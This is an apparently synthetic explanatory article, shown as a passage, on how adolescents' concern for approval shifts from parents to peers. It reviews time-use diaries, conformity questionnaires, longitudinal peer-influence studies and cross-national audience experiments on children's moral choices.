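# The developmental shift from parental to peer approval in adolescence

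## What is said to shift between childhood and adulthood

Developmental psychologists describe a shift from parental to peer approval in adolescence, in which young people come to care less about how their parents judge them and more about how people their own age do. Zanolie, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Dynamics of the Developing Adolescent Brain Through Team Science*, call the turn from parents towards peers "social reorientation". *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* defines adolescence as the period from the onset of puberty to a stable adult role in society, roughly from age 10 to 24. That range includes both fifth-graders and graduate students, and findings depend a good deal on which ages a researcher has studied.

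Approval here means a person's belief that someone else judges them or their conduct favourably. A girl who wrongly believes that her classmates admire her therefore has their approval for the purpose of explaining her behaviour. Peers are people of about the same age and standing, whether close friends, classmates or strangers.

### What changes around puberty

Puberty causes hormonal changes, and a child's social life changes at about the same time. Adults supervise less, and adolescents become more sensitive to rejection. *Wanting to matter and learning to care* cites work that ties this sensitivity specifically to pubertal maturation. Friends also take on some of the family's former roles. *Peer Acceptance Protects Global Self-esteem from Negative Effects of Low Closeness* reviews research in which young adolescents named parents as their most frequent source of support, while older ones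 found friends and romantic partners more supportive.

Baxter (2018), in *Who do adolescents spend their time with?*, analysed diaries that Australian children kept at ages 10–11, 12–13 and 14–15. Between the youngest and the oldest age, time with parents fell from 2.6 to 2.2 hours on weekdays and from 5.4 to 4.3 hours on weekend days. The children did not spend most of this time with friends instead. Time with other children, outside school and with no family or other adults present, rose by only 12 minutes on weekdays and 19 minutes on weekend days. Time alone grew much more, from 3.5 to 4.7 hours on weekdays and from 4.5 to 6.3 hours on weekend days. Even at 14–15, the children spent well over twice as much time at weekends with their parents as with other children and no adults or family present.

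These diaries probably undercount time with peers. The children did not record who was with them during lessons, and a teenager alone in a bedroom may be messaging friends. *The new social landscape* describes friends who are companions both online and offline as the new norm. The kind of time children spend with their parents also changes. *Parent-Child Shared Time From Middle Childhood to Late Adolescence*, a study of 188 White families by Lam, McHale and Crouter, found that time parent and child spent together with others present declined across adolescence, while one-on-one time peaked in early adolescence for mothers and in middle adolescence for fathers.

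Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, also reported from national time-use data that Americans aged 15 to 24 now socialize for 35 minutes a day, down from an hour twenty years ago. The teenage pattern changes in the twenties, when time with friends and time with family both start to drop as partners and children take their place, according to Our World in Data's *Who do Americans spend time with over their lives?*

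### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that teenagers turn from their parents to their peers can mean any of three things, each of which could be true even if the other two were false. It can mean that adolescents care more about peers' approval than they did as children, that peers influence adolescents' current behavior more than parents do, or that peers have a more lasting effect than parents on what adolescents are like as adults.

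Questionnaires give fair support to the claim that adolescents come to care less about their parents' approval and more about their peers'. *Audience effects on the neural correlates of relational reasoning in adolescence* summarizes research finding that fears of punishment by parents or teachers decrease between the ages of 8 and 18 while fears of social judgement increase, and that peers' approval comes to matter more for self-esteem than it did in late childhood. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* cites a similar finding that peers' opinions affect self-worth more in 13- to 17-year-olds than in 10- to 12-year-olds. But adolescents may fear punishment less because they have learned that it is mild, and still want their parents' good opinion. Peers' approval can also come to matter more without parents' approval mattering less. *Susceptibility to prosocial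 and antisocial influence in adolescence* calls peers an "additional" source of influence, which is a weaker claim than saying they replace parents.

The people whose approval an adolescent wants are not always the people who influence his behavior. A boy can want his classmates' admiration and still leave a party at ten because his father is waiting outside in the car. He can also copy classmates whose opinion of him he doesn't care about, because they seem to know which bus to take. Brown (1993) contrasted older research with newer studies in which parents still had extensive influence in adolescence, including over school achievement, drug use and self-concept. Apart from a child's intellectual ability, parents' expectations were among the strongest predictors of academic achievement. This doesn't prove that expectations improve achievement, since parents may expect more of children who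 already do well. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that peers replace parents' influence in every area.

An influence that is strong at fifteen may have no effect by thirty. Suppose a girl takes up smoking because her friends smoke, then quits at twenty when she moves away. Her brother argues with their parents every week about going to church, but at forty he takes his own children there. *The future is present in the past*, a meta-analysis of adolescents' relationships with their parents, describes two views from research on close relationships about whether such effects last. On the "enduring" view, relationships with parents give a child a lasting model of what to expect from other people, so their effects level off over the years but do not vanish. On the "revisionist" view, later experience keeps overwriting earlier experience, and the effects fade.

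Distinguishing whose approval adolescents want from who has a lasting influence on them requires a study with a long follow-up. Judith Rich Harris's group socialization theory holds that children acquire their lasting public behaviour from peer groups, not from parents. Because the theory concerns lasting influence, a survey of whom fifteen-year-olds want to please could neither confirm nor refute it.

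Arguments about this shift often bring in well-being, which is a separate matter. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, surveyed 33,824 Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18 three times, at three-month intervals, and compared each adolescent with his or her own usual level. More talk with parents than usual predicted higher well-being at the next survey. More contact with friends than usual did not, though higher well-being predicted later contact with friends. The study measured how often adolescents talked with parents and friends and how they felt, not whose approval they sought. Still, its findings are evidence against the common inference that parents matter less to teenagers because friends matter more. Ding and colleagues point out that Chinese culture emphasizes family ties more than Western cultures do, and the balance may differ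 elsewhere.

### Conformity, influence and the different kinds of peer

Conformity is changing what one says or does to match others. Influence is becoming more like one's friends or parents because of them. *What does it mean to be susceptible to influence?* treats influence as a process in which one person's behaviour elicits conformity from another, and uses "susceptibility" to mean the likelihood that this conformity will occur.

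An experiment makes the idea of conformity concrete. Slagter, da Silva Pinho and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers*, had 457 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 18 play a game in which turning over more cards could win more points but raised the risk of hitting a card that cost 250. Each pupil first played alone. Two or three weeks later the pupils played the same rounds again, this time seeing how many cards a friend or a popular classmate had chosen. The researchers then computed

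s = (C₂ − C₁) / (P − C₁)

where C₁ is the pupil's first choice, C₂ the second choice and P the peer's choice. A pupil who first took 10 cards, saw a friend take 20 and then took 14 would score 0.4, which was also the average in the study. A score of 0 means that the pupil ignored the peer, 1 means copying, and a negative score means moving away.

That number does not show why a pupil moved. People sometimes conform because they assume that others know better, which psychologists call informational influence. At other times they conform to win acceptance or avoid rejection, which is called normative influence. Normative influence often produces what *Influencing and Conforming* calls public compliance, in which people change their behaviour but not their private opinion. *Social influence* (2004) adds a third motive, the wish to keep a favourable view of oneself. Of the three, only normative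 influence directly concerns approval.

Slagter and colleagues tried to separate the motives for conforming by telling some pupils that a friend and a popular classmate would see their choices, and keeping other pupils' choices private. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they changed their choices, though a clearly larger change in front of an audience would be expected if pupils conformed mainly to win approval. Other research also points to uncertainty as a reason for conforming. In *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, adolescents chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and the younger ones were easier to sway because they were less sure what they wanted.

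The same paper reports, however, that adolescents who were more easily influenced at the start later reported slightly greater improvement in their relationships with peers. This fits the view in *Toward understanding the functions of peer influence* (2021) that conformity makes companions more alike, which helps young people form friendships and join groups. A teenager might conform out of uncertainty and still be better liked as a result.

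"Peers" also covers people who influence a teenager in very different ways. Close friends like and trust each other. Classmates are together whether or not they are friends, and a few are popular enough to set the standard for the rest. Researchers use "crowd" for a wider group, made up of everyone with the same reputation, such as athletes or rebels, whether or not they spend time together.

These distinctions affect the results, so a study that asks only about best friends will miss some of the influence of peers. In *Different peers influence different behaviors*, Leggett-James, Veenstra and colleagues followed 543 Lithuanian pupils in grades 5 to 8 for about three months. Pupils became more like their best friends in emotional problems and in problem behaviour such as breaking rules, but their social media use became more like that of the most popular classmates. Among the older pupils,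 worries about weight also became more like those of popular classmates. In the Dutch card game, friends influenced pupils slightly more than popular classmates did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included age. In *Effects of Friendship Influence and Normative Pressure on Adolescent Attitudes and Behaviors*, Zingora and Flache (2025) studied academic drive, prejudice and religiosity among 2,838 German pupils and found influence both from friends and from schoolmates of the same gender or ethnicity.

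### Three ways the balance can move

Suppose a girl is deciding whether to join the school orchestra. Her parents approve (+1) and her peers disapprove (−1). At age ten she gives her parents' view a weight of 0.7 and her peers' view a weight of 0.3, so the sum is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and she joins. At fourteen the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so the sum is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and she doesn't join. The numbers are illustrative, but they help show that the same change in behaviour can come about in quite different ways.

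One possibility is that her sensitivity has changed: a friend's scorn now hurts more than it did, and her father's praise pleases her less.

Alternatively, her sensitivity may be unchanged, and only the way she divides her time may have shifted. Suppose parents and peers are each weighted by their share of her hours. If she spends seven hours with her parents for every three with peers at age ten, and four for every six at fourteen, the weights come out the same even though she feels no differently about anyone.

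She may also consult her parents on some matters and her peers on others. Suppose she takes each question wholly to one side, and takes seven out of ten to her parents at age ten but only four at fourteen. Her parents' average weight again falls from 0.7 to 0.4, although their weight on any single question is either 1 or 0. If the orchestra is one of the questions she now takes to her peers instead, her sum jumps from +1 to −1. Her parents may still have full say over money or university.

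Different evidence bears on each possibility. An experimenter can control for hours by showing the girl one adult's opinion and one friend's opinion for equally long, then look for a difference in sensitivity. Diaries measure only hours. Baxter's figures suggest that hours cannot be the whole explanation, at least outside school, because parents lost time that peers did not gain. To learn about consultation, researchers have to ask about each topic separately. *Flourishing and Self-Control in Adolescence* notes, for example, that teenagers increasingly see friendship as an area that they, not their parents, should control. In that case, the weight that parents lose may go to the adolescent's own judgement rather than to peers.

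Adding up the weighted opinions of parents and peers means assuming that neither group changes the other's effect. *Parents and Peers in Child and Adolescent Development* introduces research on additive effects and on two alternatives, multiplicative and transactional effects, in which parents and peers alter each other's influence. For instance, a father who forbids a friendship might make that friend's opinion matter more to his child.

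### Selection and influence

If two fifteen-year-old friends both drink, a single survey at that age can't show whether one led the other into it. Only one of them may have been drinking when they met, and the other started afterwards, which would be influence. Or both may already have been drinking at fourteen and become friends because they kept meeting at the same parties. That would be selection, which means choosing friends who are already similar to oneself.

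Friends can be similar without having influenced each other. *Early Adolescent Friendship Selection Based on Externalizing Behavior* reports that young adolescents tend to pick friends at a similar stage of puberty, which friends can hardly change in each other.

To separate the two processes, researchers ask all the pupils in a class or school year to name their friends and report their own behaviour, then ask again months later. A statistical method called stochastic actor-oriented modelling uses the changes to estimate how far pupils chose friends like themselves and how far they became more like the friends they had. Zingora and Flache warn that an analysis which ignores selection can lead to false conclusions about influence. *Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior*, a meta-analysis of studies that used this method, found that adolescents choose friends who drink about as much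 as they do and also adjust their own drinking to match their friends'.

How much adolescents resemble their peers because they chose similar people, and how much because they grew more alike, depends on the relationship. In *Social contagion of academic behavior*, adolescents tended to befriend classmates who were about as engaged in schoolwork as they were, but similar engagement played no significant part in whom they admired. Over time they became more like both their friends and the classmates they admired. Initial similarity is therefore a less likely explanation for their later resemblance to admired classmates than to friends.

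## What questionnaires and follow-up studies show

Researchers first tried to measure the turn from parents to peers by asking teenagers to choose between them. For *The Adolescent Society* (1961), the sociologist James Coleman asked pupils at ten Illinois high schools whether their parents' disapproval, a teacher's disapproval or breaking with a friend would be hardest to take. Among both boys and girls, a little over half chose their parents' disapproval, about 43% chose breaking with a friend, and hardly anyone chose the teacher's disapproval.

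Parents therefore came out slightly ahead, but the comparison is uneven because breaking with a friend ends the friendship, while a parent's disapproval leaves the relationship in place. If Coleman had offered a friend's disapproval instead, more pupils would probably have picked their parents'. He also asked only high school pupils, so his figures can't show whether ten-year-olds would have answered differently.

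Coleman's question also didn't distinguish between topics. Brittain, in *Adolescent Choices and Parent-Peer Cross-Pressures* (1963), gave girls in grades 9 to 11 hypothetical dilemmas in which their parents wanted one thing and their friends another. Each girl answered two versions of every dilemma, with the parents' and friends' positions swapped. A girl who chose the same dress both times presumably just liked it, while one who changed her answer to stay on her friends' side was following them.

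As Brittain predicted, the girls sided with friends on some matters and with parents on others. They tended to follow their friends about dress, for example, and their parents about which part-time job to take. A much later review, *Transitions Into Underage and Problem Drinking*, describes a similar division. After about age 10, peers influence tastes in clothes and music and the choice of leisure activities far more than before, while parents keep their influence on religion, morality and education.

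Some of the apparent shift in allegiance may therefore come from a change in the decisions teenagers face. A fifteen-year-old may have to decide every weekend what to wear to a party, which a nine-year-old rarely does, and friends know more about this than parents do.

Thomas Berndt put the same questions to children and teenagers for *Developmental Changes in Conformity to Peers and Parents* (1979). He used two samples of roughly 250 to 275 pupils each, from third grade to the end of high school. He described situations in which friends urged the pupil to do something antisocial, neutral or helpful, and others in which parents urged something neutral or helpful. Willingness to go along with parents fell steadily with age, while willingness to follow friends into misbehaviour rose until about ninth grade (age 14 or 15) and then fell.

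Gavin and Furman (1989) summarize this and related work in what became the standard account: conformity increases in early adolescence, then declines slowly as ties to the peer group loosen. In Berndt's data, conformity to friends rises as conformity to parents falls until ninth grade, which fits the idea of a shift from one to the other. But after that, conformity to both declines.

### The supposed peak at fourteen

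For *The Vicissitudes of Autonomy in Early Adolescence* (1986), Laurence Steinberg and Susan Silverberg surveyed 865 young people aged 10 to 16. They found that emotional independence from parents grew during the same years that resistance to pressure from friends weakened, and concluded that young adolescents mostly replace dependence on their parents with dependence on their peers. In *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* (2007), Steinberg and Monahan call this reliance on peers a possible "way station" between dependence on parents and real autonomy.

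The idea implies that the turn to peers is temporary and that it should be strongest among children with the least support at home. *Transitions Into Underage and Problem Drinking* gives some support for the second point, reporting that early adolescents whose parents are too controlling or too little involved are more likely to turn to peers. But if children on average pull away from their parents as they start giving in to their friends, that doesn't show that one change causes the other, because the two changes might not be happening in the same children.

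Steinberg and Monahan also came to doubt that resistance to peers weakens at all in early adolescence. They re-examined Berndt's results and found that the rise and fall in conformity was consistent only for antisocial behaviour. In one of his two studies, conformity to friends who urged something helpful didn't differ by age. Later researchers asked mostly about misbehaviour, so a general claim about teenagers was based on questions about cheating, stealing and trespassing.

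Answers to such questions may also reflect a teenager's own willingness to misbehave rather than susceptibility to friends. A boy who says he would sneak into a cinema if his friends wanted him to may be easily led, or he may have already done it on his own. Since delinquency rises and falls over the teenage years, answers to these dilemmas would rise and fall too, even if susceptibility to friends stayed the same. Young teenagers may also enjoy sounding like rule-breakers. If children with attentive parents score as more resistant, they may actually be more resistant, misbehave less in general, or give more respectable answers.

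Steinberg and Monahan therefore wrote a new questionnaire, the Resistance to Peer Influence scale. Each of its ten items describes two kinds of people, and respondents pick the description that fits them better and mark it "sort of true" or "really true". In one item, some people go along with their friends just to keep them happy, while others refuse even though it will make their friends unhappy. Other items cover hiding an opinion for fear of ridicule, saying things one doesn't believe to win friends' respect, and taking more risks with friends than alone. Only two of the ten mention wrongdoing or breaking the law. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, with 4 the most resistant, and a person's score is the average.

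The researchers pooled four American samples, totalling 3,676 people aged 10 to 30: 686 held in juvenile detention centres or jails, 707 from similar lower-income neighbourhoods, 929 from a broader community sample, and 1,354 serious juvenile offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. More than half were thus in custody or had a serious offence on record, and 68% were male. The table gives average scores by age, for everyone and for the community sample alone.

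| Age | People | Average score, all samples | Average score, community sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 152 | 2.84 | 3.01 |
| 12 | 120 | 2.95 | 3.14 |
| 13 | 171 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| 14 | 360 | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| 15 | 530 | 2.98 | 3.10 |
| 16 | 664 | 3.02 | 3.16 |
| 17 | 695 | 3.09 | 3.26 |
| 18 | 241 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| 19 | 110 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| 20 | 114 | 3.32 | 3.43 |
| 21–22 | 196 | 3.23 | 3.21 |
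| 23–30 | 324 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

Between ages 14 and 18, the overall average rises by 0.32 points. Individual scores at those ages have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.53, so the rise is roughly 0.6 of a standard deviation. This means the average 18-year-old scores higher than about seven in ten 14-year-olds. After adjusting for sex, ethnicity, social class, sample and IQ, Steinberg and Monahan found no significant differences among ages 10 to 14 or among ages 18 to 30.

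The serious offenders also filled in the scale every six months for three years. Individuals' scores at first rose by about 0.08 points per half-year, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation a year. The rise then slowed, and scores grew little after age 20. These are changes within the same people, so a difference between generations can't explain them. However, the offenders were at least 14 when they joined, so the claim that nothing changes between 10 and 14 rests on comparing different children of different ages. Only 443 people in the whole study were under 14, so a modest dip or rise at those ages could have gone unnoticed.

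Age is also a weak predictor of any one person's resistance. The correlation between age and resistance ranged from 0.15 among White participants to 0.27 among Hispanic participants, so age accounted for between 2% and 7% of the variation in scores. Girls and women reported more resistance than boys and men at every stage, which Steinberg and Monahan took as evidence against the old view that adolescent girls are more easily influenced than boys.

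If the ability to resist peer pressure doesn't weaken after age 10, thirteen-year-olds may look so conformist because their friends push harder, as Steinberg and Monahan suggest. Whether someone conforms depends on both the pressure and the capacity to resist it. For example, a child who can withstand 3 units of pressure at both ten and thirteen will give in only at thirteen if her friends apply 2 units at ten and 4 at thirteen. Pupils sort themselves into crowds in early adolescence and police each other's clothes and music to set their own crowd apart, which suggests that the pressure does rise. *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It* (2026) likewise describes exposure to delinquent friends as growing from early to mid-adolescence, while adults supervise less, then shrinking as social circles widen and friends themselves stop offending.

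On this account, the teenager's environment changes more than her character does. This also fits poorly with the original way-station idea, in which young adolescents become more dependent on peers. Steinberg and Monahan try to defend the idea by arguing that we shouldn't expect resistance to peer influence to grow until children have finished separating from their parents. Resistance that stays flat from age 10 to 14 is consistent with that argument, but also with many other theories.

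Newer studies don't settle whether susceptibility to peer influence peaks in adolescence. In *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence*, participants aged 11 to 18 rated how likely they were to do various good and bad things, saw ratings that supposedly came from other adolescents, and rated again. Younger participants shifted their ratings further towards the others', for both good and bad behaviour. *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence* (2015) likewise reports a steady decline in influence from late childhood. Like Steinberg and Monahan's results, these show no rise towards age 14, but they show susceptibility falling before then rather than staying level. The task may explain part of the difference. Younger participants may have shifted further because they were less sure of their answers, which the Resistance to Peer Influence scale doesn't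 measure.

Recent work also suggests that resistance to peer influence keeps growing somewhat past 18. In *Pathways to honesty* (2025), which covers ages 14 to 26, the average resistance score at 20 was 3.35, almost the same as Steinberg and Monahan's 3.32, and was still rising, though more and more slowly. *Trajectories of Bystander Behaviors in Bullying during Secondary Education* (2025) followed pupils in Spanish secondary schools from seventh to tenth grade. Among the 875 who consistently took the side of bullied classmates, reported conformity to peer pressure fell from 1.49 to 1.40. Among the 67 who increasingly backed the bullies, it rose from 1.61 to 1.99. The average can therefore stay flat or fall slightly while a small group of teenagers becomes much more compliant, and these may be the teenagers adults remember.

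All these figures are self-reported. Every age group in Steinberg and Monahan's study averaged well above 2.5, the midpoint of the scale, so even the ten-year-olds saw themselves as more independent than not. The researchers checked for boasting among the serious offenders with questions designed to catch people who claim to be perfect ("I am always nice to everyone"). Those who claimed perfection scored very slightly lower on resistance, which suggests that boasting did not inflate the scores. Evidence that the scores match behaviour is weaker. Among offenders whose closest friends were in their twenties, those with below-average resistance showed a 33% greater increase in aggressive offending over six months than those with above-average resistance. But when interviewers told 473 adolescents that their peers disagreed with them about a legal decision, such as whether to confess to the police,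 resistance scores barely predicted who changed their minds. The correlation was −0.08 and was not statistically significant.

Steinberg and Monahan acknowledge that their findings concern only how people describe their own ability to resist peer influence. An eighteen-year-old may describe herself as independent because she has become so, or because eighteen-year-olds like to see themselves that way. The scale also has no questions about parents, so it doesn't measure whether teenagers who give in less to their friends listen more to their parents.

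### Following friends over time

Someone who has picked up a habit from her friends may not know it, so asking her about it has limited value. Follow-up studies get around this. Many of them use a simpler analysis than stochastic actor-oriented modelling, with an equation of this form:

Y₂ = a + b·Y₁ + c·F₁ + e

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the teenager's drinking at the first and second surveys, F₁ is her friends' drinking at the first survey, a is a constant, and e is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient b shows how far her earlier drinking predicts her later drinking, and c estimates her friends' influence. If she resembles her friends only because of selection, Y₁ already includes that resemblance, so her friends' drinking should add nothing to the prediction and c should be zero. If c is above zero, then of two girls who drank the same amount at first, the one with heavier-drinking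 friends tends to drink more later.

*A Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Peer Influence Effects in Childhood and Adolescence* (Giletta and colleagues, 2021) pooled 233 longitudinal estimates of peer influence from 60 studies covering many kinds of behaviour and found an average coefficient of 0.08. *A meta-analysis study on peer influence and adolescent substance use* (Watts, Hamza and colleagues, 2024) pooled 99 estimates from 27 studies of people aged 10 to 19 and found an average of 0.147 for use of alcohol, tobacco, marijuana and combinations of these.

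Both coefficients are in standard deviations. If the number of days a month on which teenagers drink has a standard deviation of 5, and their friends' number does too, the coefficients can be converted into days. Suppose two girls drink equally often now, but the first girl's friends drink on 5 more days a month than the second girl's. With a coefficient of 0.08, the first girl will on average drink on 0.4 more days a month than the second at the next survey, or about five more days a year. With 0.147, the difference is about 0.7 days a month, or nine a year. The same difference in friends' drinking would move an exactly average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd with a coefficient of 0.08, and to the 56th with 0.147.

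That is a small change, but such changes can add up over several surveys if the friends stay the same. Suppose b is 0.6, so that 60% of any difference carries over to the next survey. After one interval, the girl with heavier-drinking friends is 0.08 standard deviations ahead. After two, she is ahead by 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.08, or about 0.13, and the gap levels off at 0.08 / (1 − 0.6), or 0.20. In the drinking example, that is one extra day a month. Teenage friendships often end well before then, and her friends may also start to drink less because of her.

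The coefficients may be too high or too low. Surveys measure drinking imperfectly, so controlling for a girl's reported drinking doesn't fully control for her real drinking, and some of the similarity that brought the friends together is mistaken for influence. A shop that starts selling beer to minors would also inflate the estimate by leading the whole group to drink more. On the other hand, the coefficients leave out any influence the friends had on her before the first survey, because its effects are already included in Y₁. They also leave out pressure from people the researchers didn't ask about, and the Lithuanian study of best friends and popular classmates found that different peers can matter for different behaviours.

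In some studies researchers ask the friends what they drink, and in others they ask the teenager what she thinks her friends drink. Drinkers may assume that everyone else drinks too, which would make friends look more influential in the second kind of study. Watts and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied between studies of perceived and actual use, and also between substances. When they tested five features of the studies together, however, none had a significant effect on its own, so they couldn't say which one explained the variation. Perceived use is still worth measuring, because a teenager who wrongly believes that all his friends smoke can feel pressure to smoke.

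The two meta-analyses are good evidence that friends influence each other during adolescence. They provide little evidence about whether friends have replaced parents, because neither gives a comparable average for parents, whose influence could be larger or smaller than the 0.08 for friends. The typical study also follows pupils for months or a few years, so it can't show how much of the difference lasts into adulthood.

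### How parents affect which crowd a teenager joins

The equation leaves out how a teenager acquired her friends, and her parents may have played a part in that. Brown, Mounts and colleagues (1993), in *Parenting Practices and Peer Group Affiliation in Adolescence*, proposed that parents influence their children's peer group indirectly. In their model, parenting affects how a teenager behaves, her behaviour gives her a reputation, and other pupils place her in a crowd based on it. The crowd then mostly reinforces the habits that led them to place her there.

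The study covered 3,781 pupils, mostly in their mid-teens, at six American high schools. The researchers had groups of pupils list the school's crowds, then asked at least ten raters in each grade to assign their schoolmates to one. They didn't ask pupils to name their own crowd. A boy whom four of ten raters called a jock scored 0.4 for that crowd. The analysis used six crowds that raters in all the schools recognized: populars, jocks, brains, normals, druggies and outcasts.

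The pupils also reported how much their parents stressed achievement, for example by helping with homework or going to school events, and how much their parents monitored them, meaning how much they knew about the pupil's friends, money and whereabouts. They also said how often they and their parents made decisions together about matters such as curfews and classes. Pupils whose parents monitored them more used fewer drugs (a correlation of −0.27), and pupils whose parents stressed achievement more got better grades (0.26). Pupils with good grades and low drug use were in turn more likely to belong to the brains, while those with poor grades and high drug use were more likely to belong to the druggies.

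Brown and colleagues then tested whether pupils' behaviour linked parenting to crowd membership. They started with nine significant associations between a parenting practice and the child's crowd. When they controlled for the pupil's grades, drug use and self-reliance, five were no longer significant and three became much weaker. Only the association between parents' emphasis on achievement and membership of the jocks stayed as strong.

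After controlling for background factors such as sex, ethnicity, family structure and school, the three parenting measures explained only a small share of the differences in crowd membership, from 0.1% for outcasts to 2.6% for druggies. Adding the pupils' own behaviour raised the figure for druggies to 17.5%, but that includes everything that affects drug use and grades, not only parents. Brown and colleagues argue that their numbers understate parents' influence, because most pupils had low scores for most crowds, which makes any association look weaker, and because a parent's influence on a fifteen-year-old's reputation may have begun when the child was six.

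The numbers could also overstate parents' influence. All the pupils answered at about the same time, so the study can't show that parenting came first. How much parents know about where their son goes at night, for example, depends largely on what he tells them, and a boy who is at the library has less reason to keep quiet about it than a boy who is smoking marijuana. Good behaviour may therefore produce high monitoring scores, rather than the reverse. The pupils also reported both their parents' conduct and their own grades and drug use, so a general tendency to give positive or negative answers would link the two. Brown and colleagues cite follow-up research on younger children in which parents' discipline and monitoring predicted later behaviour, which then predicted the company the children kept. That strengthens the case for their order of events, but parents and children also share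 genes, and a study of one child per family can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

If the model is even partly right, Coleman's question was misleading, and better wording couldn't have fixed it. A sixteen-year-old girl might say that losing her best friend would be harder to bear than her mother's disapproval, but she may have met that friend in the honours class her mother talked her into taking.

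### Whose approval goes with self-worth

In questionnaires, giving in to friends is only weakly linked to caring what they think. Among the serious offenders in Steinberg and Monahan's study, resistance to peer influence had a correlation of only −0.14 with agreeing with "I worry what others think of me." Researchers therefore have to ask about approval separately.

Susan Harter, a developmental psychologist at the University of Denver, spent several decades asking children and adolescents how much they liked themselves as people, and how far their parents, teachers, classmates and close friends approved of and supported them. Her questions described "some" people one way and "other" people another, so that neither answer would sound shameful. Steinberg and Monahan later borrowed this format. Self-worth was most closely associated with approval from parents and classmates. The association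 was weaker for close friends' approval than for classmates', perhaps because a friend's approval comes with the friendship and doesn't have to be earned. The association with parents' approval did not weaken as children became adolescents.

This last result fits poorly with a simple shift from parents to peers, though peers' approval does seem to become more important in adolescents' own accounts. In *Conceptions and perceived influence of peer groups* (1988), researchers interviewed 72 boys and girls in fifth, eighth and eleventh grade, and the older ones more often said that a group's acceptance or rejection affected how they judged themselves. They also saw the group's influence as wider. Fifth-graders thought it mainly affected shared activities and social behaviour, while older pupils mentioned appearance, illicit acts, attitudes and values.

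Harter's correlations could also arise because people who like themselves assume that others like them too. In *The Perceived Directionality of the Link Between Approval and Self-Worth* (1996), she, Clare Stocker and Nancy Robinson asked young adolescents how they saw the connection. Some said that they liked themselves because others approved of them, some said that others approved of them because they liked themselves, and some saw no connection. Those who based their self-worth on approval were more preoccupied with what peers thought, felt that peers' approval went up and down more, and had lower self-worth. It isn't clear which came first here either, since a girl might become preoccupied with her classmates' opinions because they keep changing their minds about her.

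*The Link Between Self-Esteem and Social Relationships* (2020), by Michelle Harris and Ulrich Orth, combined about fifty longitudinal samples of children and adults. Good relationships predicted a later rise in self-esteem, and self-esteem predicted a later improvement in relationships, both with a coefficient of 0.08. Both readings of Harter's correlations therefore appear to be partly right. Each effect is small over one interval, about the same size as the average influence of friends on behaviour.

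Harris and Orth's measure covers the quality of relationships in general, which is broader than approval. *Subjective and Objective Peer Approval Evaluations and Self-Esteem Development*, by Vanessa Gruenenfelder-Steiger, Michelle Harris and Helmut Fend (2016), tests approval more directly. It uses a long-running German study that surveyed the same adolescents from age 12 to 16 and measured both how much approval pupils believed they had and what their classmates actually thought of them. Each measure predicted slightly higher self-esteem later on, after allowing for self-esteem at the start, but self-esteem did not predict later approval. A teenager's actual standing therefore matters to some extent, as well as her belief about it, perhaps because classmates who like her invite her to things.

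## Experiments that set adults against peers

Harter's correlations show whose approval is linked to self-worth, but not how a child would act differently if someone else were judging her. In the 1960s, Urie Bronfenbrenner, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested this by asking children how they would behave in awkward situations and varying who they thought would see their answers.

*Moral Conformity in Open and Closed Groups* (Shepherd, 1976) describes the full procedure. The children, usually 11 or 12 years old, hear short stories in which their friends want to do something that adults would presumably dislike. In one story, they find the teacher's lost sheet of questions and answers for the next day's quiz, and some of the friends suggest keeping quiet about it. The child marks whether she would go along or refuse, and whether she is absolutely certain, fairly certain or only guessing.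 Each answer scores between −2.5, for a child who is absolutely certain she would follow her friends, and +2.5, for one who is absolutely certain she would do what adults want. Totals therefore range from −30 to +30 on a form with twelve stories, and from −25 to +25 on early forms, which had ten.

Every child fills in three forms, each with new stories. Before the first, the researcher promises that only the scientists will see the answers. Before one of the other two, the researcher says that the parents are curious and will see a chart of each child's answers, by name, at a meeting the following week. Before the other, the researcher says that the chart will hang on the classroom wall and that the teacher will leave the room while the pupils look at it. The order of these two announcements varies between classes.

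The researcher tells the children at the end that no chart will go up. The deception seems necessary. When Beloff and Patton, two researchers in Britain, asked children only to imagine that parents or classmates would see their answers, the answers varied too little to be useful.

The table shows results for fifteen groups of children, most of which Shepherd reprints from a 1975 paper by Bronfenbrenner and his colleagues. Each change is the difference from the same group's score when it expected no audience.

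| Children | Score with no audience | Change if parents would see | Change if classmates would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, boarding schools | 13.82 | +1.80 | +1.22 |
| Hungary | 13.28 | +1.89 | +0.46 |
| Soviet Union, day schools | 11.81 | +0.68 | +0.51 |
| Czechoslovakia | 10.36 | +0.02 | −2.72 |
| Poland | 6.94 | +0.66 | −3.04 |
| Japan | 3.77 | +0.85 | −0.87 |
| Great Britain | 3.71 | −0.59 | −2.66 |
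| Canada | 3.58 | +0.69 | −2.67 |
| Israel, city | 2.77 | −1.55 | −2.25 |
| United States | 2.43 | +0.53 | −1.16 |
| Israel, kibbutz (collective settlement) | 2.26 | −0.46 | −1.64 |
| West Germany | 1.79 | +2.64 | +0.47 |
| Scotland | 1.31 | +0.46 | −3.20 |
| Netherlands | 1.27 | +0.83 | −1.11 |
| Switzerland | −1.59 | +0.83 | −2.32 |

In eleven of the fifteen groups, children moved away from adult standards when they thought their classmates would see their answers. The 158 American children did too, but their average score dropped by only 1.16 points. Each step on the answer scale is worth one point, so this is equivalent to each child changing about one answer on the whole form by one step. The averages come without any measure of spread, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

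In both Soviet groups, by contrast, children moved towards adult standards almost as much when they expected their classmates to see their answers as when they expected their parents to see them.

### What classmates are thought to approve of

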